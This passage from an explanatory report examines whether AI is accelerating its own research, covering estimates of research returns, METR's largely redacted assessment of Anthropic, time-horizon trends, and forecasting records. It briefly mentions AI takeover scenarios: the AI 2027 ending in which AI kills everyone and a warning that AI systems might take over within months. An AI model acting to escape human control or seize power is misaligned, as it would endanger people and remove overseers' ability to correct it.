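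### Forethought's estimates and their ceiling

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated the size of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They put r between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI can fully automate AI research, with a median of 1.2. They also assumed that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster.

Software cannot improve forever, so the model needs an upper limit. Davidson and Houlden assumed that after full automation, software could still become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient, and that r would fall as it approached the limit. Under these assumptions, they estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

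The estimate of the ceiling is a guess that spans ten orders of magnitude, and even its lower end allows about 20 doublings. If r stayed at 1.2 and the first doubling took four months, the first ten doublings would take 25 months and the next ten only eight. A low ceiling would stop the explosion early, but the explosion might still reach it too fast for anyone to react.

The estimates of r may be too high for the same reason as those of L for science as a whole. They come from periods when equipment, in this case computers, grew along with the number of researchers.

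### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the feedback would last. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) argues that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not given strong enough evidence for it. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find, and he cites the 18-fold rise in research effort that Bloom and his colleagues found for computer chips.

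That example shows diminishing returns, but it also gives a high value of r. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Because effort grew fairly steadily, cumulative effort rose by about the same factor, which makes r about 5. Chip research depended on people, and better chips did not supply more of them, so progress did not explode. Progress need not slow even as ideas become much harder to find, if each idea adds enough new researchers.

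Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced only roughly linear gains in ability, as happened with chess ratings and weather forecasts over several decades. This is good evidence that a millionfold gain in efficiency would not make a system a million times more capable in any ordinary sense, but it does not rule out acceleration. If each doubling adds ten points of ability and takes 29% less time than the last, ability still grows at an increasing rate.

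His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. AI researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and more researchers would have to share the same chips. Suppose research output depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on computing for experiments to the power 0.45. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the AI workforce multiplies research output by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If r is the return to research output, it then has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, before progress speeds up. At r = 1.5, each doubling would take 8% longer than the last, whereas without the chip constraint it would take 21% less time.

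Nobody knows how well thinking can replace experiments in AI research. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing. One version gave about 2.6, meaning labour can easily make up for scarce computing. A second version, which took into account that useful experiments get bigger as the largest models do, gave a value close to zero, meaning extra labour would soon be almost useless without more computing. The same data support both conclusions, so this method can't yet establish whether a shortage of chips would stop an intelligence explosion.

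AI can speed up research without causing a lasting acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote for METR in July 2026, introduces a paper that models both effects. If AI made every researcher ten times faster and then stopped improving, progress would jump, then slow down as the easier ideas ran out. Acceleration sustains itself only if improvements in AI keep adding research labour faster than the remaining ideas get harder.

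### From lines of code to research

AI companies hold most of the direct evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. The company warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

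Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how large the gain in research productivity could be. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not sped up anything else they do. In the simplest production function, eight times as much code then makes a researcher 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as productive.

This result hardly changes with the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities from 0.5 to 2. If other work is a tight constraint, researchers will have moved most of their time to it, so AI must have made coding much faster for the amount of code to rise eightfold. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will have spent more time coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same increase.

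The eightfold rise is also evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding took half the time, even instant coding could at most have doubled output, and researchers would have had no use for eight times as much code. But Kwa assumes that researchers write code only when it is worth their time. He gives examples from METR of code that people would never have written by hand, such as a program to draw a chart of a project's tasks.

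Code written with AI may also take more lines to do the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with a middle value of 1.83 reduces Kwa's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and a version of his model in which AI helps less with important code gives a gain of 1.84 to 2.08. His central estimate is about 2.5, though he says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

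If researchers work 2.5 times as fast, AI progress speeds up by less than that, because it also depends on computing power. Kwa accounts for this by raising the gain in labour to the power of 0.55, an exponent that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had proposed. A 2.83-fold gain for researchers then makes research as a whole 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the overall speed takes a gain of about 3.5 times.

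### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside examination is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic employees, and the company gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing, its own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for future models.

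METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year the company made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two.

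The interval covers statistical error within one way of doing the analysis. When METR varied choices such as which models and dates to include, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean progress has hardly sped up, to 2.9. The estimate also falls to about 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, but its unreleased models also give a fuller picture of its recent progress than outsiders have of other companies' progress. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump, at the model Mythos, followed by the old rate of progress.

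That difference matters for any forecast because a single jump would raise the average for the year without making the following year any faster. METR's internal data make a lasting acceleration more likely, but they cover few models and only about a year.

The unit of measurement also adds some doubt, because a point on a capability index is not a fixed quantity like a metre. Combining the benchmarks differently could stretch or compress the upper part of the scale. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report two further cautions from METR. The acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper.

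### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A faster pace could have causes other than AI. The most obvious is faster growth in the computing power used for training, but METR was confident that this growth had not sped up. Its staff guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and better human ideas or other changes for the rest. METR's reasons for this guess are among the parts that Anthropic removed.

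Most of the help still came from people using AI as a research assistant. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that. These figures are weak evidence because they come from informal Slack polls and interviews. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff have far better tools and more practice, but people may still misjudge work they did not do by hand.

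Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a reason to take the figure of 12 more seriously. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She reasons backwards from a doubling of overall progress:

1. Overall progress comes from more training computing as well as better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
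2. Better methods need experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour still, perhaps ten times as much.

Cotra adds that a tenfold gain of this kind is worth more than having ten times as many staff, because it is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes.

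Her answer is close to what the employees reported, but the agreement proves little. The second step squares any error in the first, and she says the true figure could be much more or much less than ten. Kwa needs only a 3.5-fold gain for his doubling, mainly because he measures the pace of research and leaves out growth in training compute. Cotra's argument still shows that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling research labour.

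### The redacted evidence

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

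McCandlish's reason is plausible, since a description of what speeds up research would help others speed up theirs. But readers still cannot check the most important steps. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several reasonable interpretations, and its own staff disagreed about some of it, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. That judgement is stronger evidence than a company's account of itself, because METR accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. A study that other researchers could repeat would be stronger evidence than either.

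### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's safety policy gives it a practical reason to measure its speed. The policy sets a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress", which Anthropic reaches when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

The company's published estimates rose through 2026. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. That section relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to show much. In April, the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the effect of AI "well short of" a doubling. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026),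 the August risk report called research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

METR also read the private version of the August report, which Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares with the public version. The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. METR judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

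According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 times in a card for one of its smaller Haiku models. METR's figure is 1.9, and he attributes the increase from 1.7 to newer internal models. In early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. McCandlish promised a further report on the speed of progress and on where the company stood against its policy.

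Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed it, though METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The central estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data cannot show whether the company is above or below the threshold of 2. A threshold this hard to measure gives poor warning, because people may still be disputing the estimate after the company has passed it.

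### Research without a human to set the direction

A large speed-up with people in charge does not mean that AI could continue the research without them. Kirgis and colleagues tested this more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers then judged the results and rejected both. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result.

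Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and the reviewers may have been stricter because they knew their own findings. But the pattern fits the Mythos Preview system card, which reported that the acceleration was mostly in carrying out engineering work and less in research judgement.

Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI cannot speed up limits the overall gain. If choosing questions and interpreting results took 20% of a researcher's time and AI did not help with them, the researcher could become at most five times as productive. A 12-fold gain requires that the work AI cannot speed up took less than about 8% of the original time. So either AI now helps with judgement too, or judgement takes less time than researchers tend to think, or the employees' estimate is too high. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were also older than the internal models behind METR's findings, and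 a gap in judgement could close in a generation or two of models.

### Looking for a ceiling

METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months. Anthropic removed most of its analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. METR had seen unusually good data, but its forecast covers only those 12 months.

Cotra extrapolates further, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive reading of the trend implies superintelligence within a year. If Anthropic's pace instead stays at 1.9 times the old rate, three more years will bring 5.7 years of progress at the old rate, compared with 14 if the pace compounds to twice the old rate in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third.

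We can't distinguish these cases using the 1.9-fold acceleration, because we can't infer r from it. Over the same year, Anthropic bought more computing, hired more people and moved more of its research to AI. Moving work to AI can raise the pace even if r is well below 1, but the company can do it only once for each kind of work. After AI does nearly all the work, progress will keep accelerating only if the returns to research are high enough or the supply of chips grows fast enough. Kwa estimates that computing grows about threefold a year. With an exponent of 0.45, that alone multiplies research input by about 1.6 each year, so progress could stay fast for some time even if r were below 1.

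To estimate r, researchers would need to observe several doublings of software efficiency and know how much labour and computing went into each. Anthropic and its rivals could collect these figures now. If doublings kept getting faster after the computing for experiments stopped growing, r would probably be above 1 in the simple model. If each doubling took longer than the last, the feedback would be too weak to sustain itself on fixed hardware.

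Neither result would show where growth will level off. Early growth on an S-curve looks much the same whether the limit is ten doublings away or fifty. Davidson and Houlden therefore had to assume a ceiling, and METR's data give no reason to choose a lower or higher one. The physical limits on computing are too far away to serve as the ceiling.

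## How AI forecasts are made and how they have turned out

Nobody has found the ceiling or measured r well, so any date for advanced AI has to be a forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) divides forecasting methods into statistical ones, which mostly extend a measured trend, and judgmental ones, which collect people's opinions. It treats scenarios as a separate aid. Some researchers also build mathematical models of AI research, which need both measured trends and a good deal of judgment.

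### Old predictions of human-level AI

Individual predictions have a poor record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The experts disagreed with one another as much as the non-experts did, and their dates followed much the same pattern as the predictions that had already failed.

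If forecasters could see human-level AI getting closer, the gap between when they wrote and when they expected it to arrive should have shrunk over the decades. The collection of forecasts probably overrepresents early dates, because someone who expects AI in 200 years has little reason to publish a date. A poor record also doesn't prove that recent forecasts are wrong, since someone who predicted in 2010 that AI would arrive in twenty years could still be right.

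### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey avoids some of this selection by putting the same question to a defined group. The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known series. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they called "high-level machine intelligence". They asked others about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

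Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, attribute the later date to the fact that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. This explanation is wrong, because Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations therefore shouldn't be later than the date for tasks, let alone 69 years later. Most of the gap must come from the wording of the questions. Different people answered each one, so no respondent had to reconcile the two dates.

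Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. Some respondents gave the year by which an event had a 50% chance of happening, while others gave the chance of it happening within a fixed number of years. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences can shift the estimated date by 10 to 15 years.

In 2022 the corresponding estimates were 2060 and 2164, so within one year the first moved 13 years earlier and the second 48. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys. If two products can move the average opinion that far, the earlier opinion was not firm, even though they may have been good reasons to expect AI sooner.

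It is too early to check the 2047 forecast, but some others can already be checked. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the median respondent expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. In November 2025, about 25 years ahead of that forecast, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90. The median respondent also expected that within six years a robot would be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant, but no robot could do this by 2022. Respondents expected the mathematics result too late and the laundry robot too early, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of years would not correct their forecasts.

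### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tournaments give people more time to think and a reason to be accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent several months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. They estimated the chances of catastrophe (at least 10% of humanity dying within five years) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 people remaining).

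| Median estimate of the chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap, even though both groups had read the same arguments and could question each other.

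In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's shorter-range forecasts. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and experts about 25%.

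The experts gave the Olympiad result 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7, times as much probability, so the result favours them by that factor. The same factor does not apply to their forecasts of extinction. The four AI questions all depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one test than to four. Extinction also depends on what people do with the models and whether they can control them. The institute found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of the long-range risk.

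### Standing panels and forecasting websites

Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing panel of AI experts. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' figures together imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%).

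The institute itself has warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel is therefore repeating the tournament's error, at least on benchmarks. Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so whether the panel is also wrong about AGI depends on how well benchmark scores predict performance in those occupations.

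In July 2026, the median forecast on the website Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032, about 18 years before the expert panel's date. The Metaculus question also requires skill with a robot, which the panel's definition does not, so definitions can't explain the whole difference. People who choose to forecast AI on a website may be better informed about it than the panel, or only more enthusiastic about it. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

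### How METR measures a time horizon

Statistical forecasting has one early success in AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that in 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would beat the world champion in 1997. Chess suits this method because people and programs can be rated on the same scale, whereas AI in general has no such scale.

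METR proposed one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. METR first times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has the model try the same tasks many times and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and s measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

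For example, *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion on LessWrong, gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points make s about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. If the curve held for very short tasks, GPT-5 would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about half a minute or less.

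### Extending the trend

METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By January 2026, with a revised set of tasks, it put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period and 89 days since 2024. In November METR updated its results again. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models had reached a horizon of about one working week, and that the doubling time was 3.6 months.

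The choice of doubling time makes a large difference after only two years, as the table shows for a model that starts with a 40-hour horizon. A working year here is 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | New horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 300 times | 6 working years |
| 3.6 months | about 100 times | 2 working years |
| 4 months | 64 times | 15 working months |
| 196 days | 13 times | 3 working months |

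METR's doubling times of 89 days and 196 days come from the same table of results and differ only in how far back the trend goes, so a forecaster has to decide whether whatever sped up progress in 2024 will last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable share of their computing on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and could no longer increase that share as quickly. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had apparently not begun by November 2026.

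Ajeya Cotra made a more careful forecast in January 2026. She expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called this much too conservative, because METR had already measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If the November figure of a working week is right, the result is close to her 80th percentile. She had given an outcome that high about a one in five chance, so her range was less wrong than she feared, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

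### Why the horizon is getting harder to measure

METR's estimates have become less precise as models have improved. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12, which is over a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Cotra explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would take on them instead of timing anyone. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, its few failures are weak evidence of where its limit is. Lee suggested in April that the chart might soon be obsolete (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

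METR responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities needed for AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

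These failures fit what is known about training. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for most code and mathematics. Training a model to choose a new research direction this way is much harder, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. The horizon could therefore keep doubling on checkable tasks while judgement improves at a different rate.

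Witkin had already made related objections in *Against the METR graph*, which lists differences between METR's original tasks and real work, most of which METR had acknowledged. In METR's tasks, computers do the scoring, no other agents take part, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed too few people and chose them from among its own contacts.

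Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that 50% success is a low bar. This objection affects the forecast date more than the trend, since Witkin grants that horizons at 80% success have grown at a similar rate. GPT-5's horizons at 50% and 80% success are about two and a half doublings apart. If horizons double every four months, models should reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about ten months after they reach 50%. For 99% success, the delay would be nearly three years, if the curve is accurate that far out.

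How reliable a model has to be also depends on the task. A payroll system that worked half the time would be useless. But *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that for tasks such as scientific breakthroughs, any success rate would be transformative. Astra solved only two of the 68 Erdős problems on its first attempts, but a proof that a computer can check is worth having no matter how many other attempts failed.

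### Time horizons on real work

The best test of the trend is work that people needed done. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks for OpenAI's researchers without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code.

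Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from this and similar data that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do. A rough calculation partly supports this. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October, which is about an eighteenth of a 40-hour week. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, which agrees with Naam's claim that the horizon at higher success rates has grown far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

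The same calculation is less favourable to him at 50% success, where the horizon doubled about every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but still very fast. Both results are crude, because two points determine each curve and the 80% figures lie outside the range of the data.

Part of the gap in level may come from whose work is timed. In its 2025 paper, METR found that hired contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's software as its own staff, who already knew the code. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours could take a newcomer more than a day. METR's horizon may therefore be a fair guide to whether AI can replace a new contractor, but a poor guide to whether it can replace an experienced employee.

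### The AI Futures model

Extending a trend line does not account for AI speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has built a model that includes this feedback. The model's main quantity is effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by improvements in software. As effective compute grows, AI writes more of the code for experiments and gets better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the group calls research taste. Both make software improve faster, which raises effective compute further.

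Forecasters have to specify how much effective compute it would take to fully automate coding, and this is mostly a judgement. The group first chose the amount by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that this method has huge weaknesses. It isn't clear what horizon, if any, would let a company do without human programmers, and people disagree about whether the horizon will double faster as AI improves.

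A method added in August uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A useless tool has an uplift of 1, so the method subtracts 1 and extrapolates the growth of the excess. Suppose uplift is 1.5 today, the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, and full automation means an uplift of 33. The excess has to grow from 0.5 to 32, which takes six doublings, or three years. With this method, nobody has to decide what horizon is long enough, but someone still has to choose the final uplift, and early values often come from programmers' own estimates.

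In December 2025 a new version of the model put full automation of coding around three years later than the group's earlier model had, mainly because the group expected less help from AI before automation was complete. The date moved more than a year earlier in April 2026 and slightly earlier again in August. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. The group defines this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it.

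METR's finding in November that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed caused a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making that progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been around 2030, according to Mowshowitz. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

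They reached the new date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Extend programmers' and researchers' reports of uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point on a capability index | July to December 2027 |
| Keep only the model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

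Most of the rows depend on information from one company over about a year, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their uplift, or if METR's 1.9-fold acceleration is partly noise, several of these dates will be wrong in the same direction.

The last method needs particular caution. The group runs the model many times with different settings and discards the runs that don't match the evidence. Out of 10,000 of Kokotajlo's runs, fewer than 400 would remain, and the new forecast would come entirely from those. This makes sense if the model is sound and its settings were wrong, but a large surprise is also evidence that the model itself is faulty. Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of a serious fault at 10%, and the chance of such a speed-up at 20% if the model was faulty and 4% if it was sound. After the speed-up, the chance of a fault is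 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.04), or about 36%. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but reached no strong conclusion.

Other forecasters had made a similar mistake. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But METR would not have been surprised if the true figure for the whole acceleration were as low as 1.3. In that case, Greenblatt could have been right and the November revision would be far too large.

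### AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025 with the blogger Scott Alexander. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and a superintelligence by the end of that year. In one ending, the United States and China race each other and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

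A detailed scenario is less likely to come true than any single part of it. If a scenario has ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%. The detail is still useful because it gives critics dates and numbers to check.

Some early forecasts were too high. Commenters in *tdko's Shortform* noted in August 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, was 75%, while the scenario had predicted 85% by then. The forecast behind the scenario also included a curve on which the 80% time horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, and no model METR measured that year came close to four hours.

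In February 2026 the scenario's creators graded its predictions for 2025. Measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the predicted events were on schedule. At that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028 instead of March 2027.

By November, the same people considered reality five months ahead of the scenario, but they had changed what they measured. In February they mostly used benchmark scores and similar figures for 2025, and in November they compared how much AI was speeding up AI research. Changing measures lets a forecaster choose the favourable one, even unintentionally. A fair test would fix the measures in advance and report all of them each time. Naam's comparison with tasks inside OpenAI, for example, would still put reality well behind the scenario.

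The group had published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, by August 2026. Lifland and colleagues cite it for the international agreement they would like to see after a pause in AI development. The scenario describes a course the group recommends, so its accuracy as a prediction matters less than whether governments could carry out each step and whether the steps would work.

### Whether the methods support one another

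Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. But the methods are not fully independent, because people who answer surveys and people who build models read the same announcements and look at the same METR chart. Within days of METR's assessment of Anthropic, several well-known forecasters had revised their views. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned that AI systems might take over within six to 12 months. These revisions are not separate pieces of evidence, because they were based on a single assessment, and much of the support for it had been removed from public view.

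Mowshowitz makes the opposite criticism, that forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies were already describing the same acceleration. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Sarma and colleagues point out that, for all these methods, almost no AGI forecasts have reached their dates, so nobody can check whether events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. They consider trends in computing power and investment more informative than opinions about a single arrival date. They advise governments to prepare for several plausible futures, including an early arrival, and to choose in advance the observations that would make them change their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help.

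How soon that happens depends on the measure. A three-week project takes a person about 120 hours. If the horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, models would be able to complete half of such projects after about six months. If it starts at the two and a quarter hours implied by OpenAI's data and doubles every five months, they would need almost two and a half years to reach that point. A government that wants to use this trigger would have to specify the tasks and the success rate before the first company announces that it has reached the trigger.

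## How far ahead a forecast or a calculated bound can be trusted

Almost no AGI forecasts have reached their target dates, so the best evidence on how long a forecast stays useful comes from other fields. A few researchers have scored political forecasts made 25 years ahead, and others have tested thousands of technology forecasts against what happened.

### Political forecasts over 25 years

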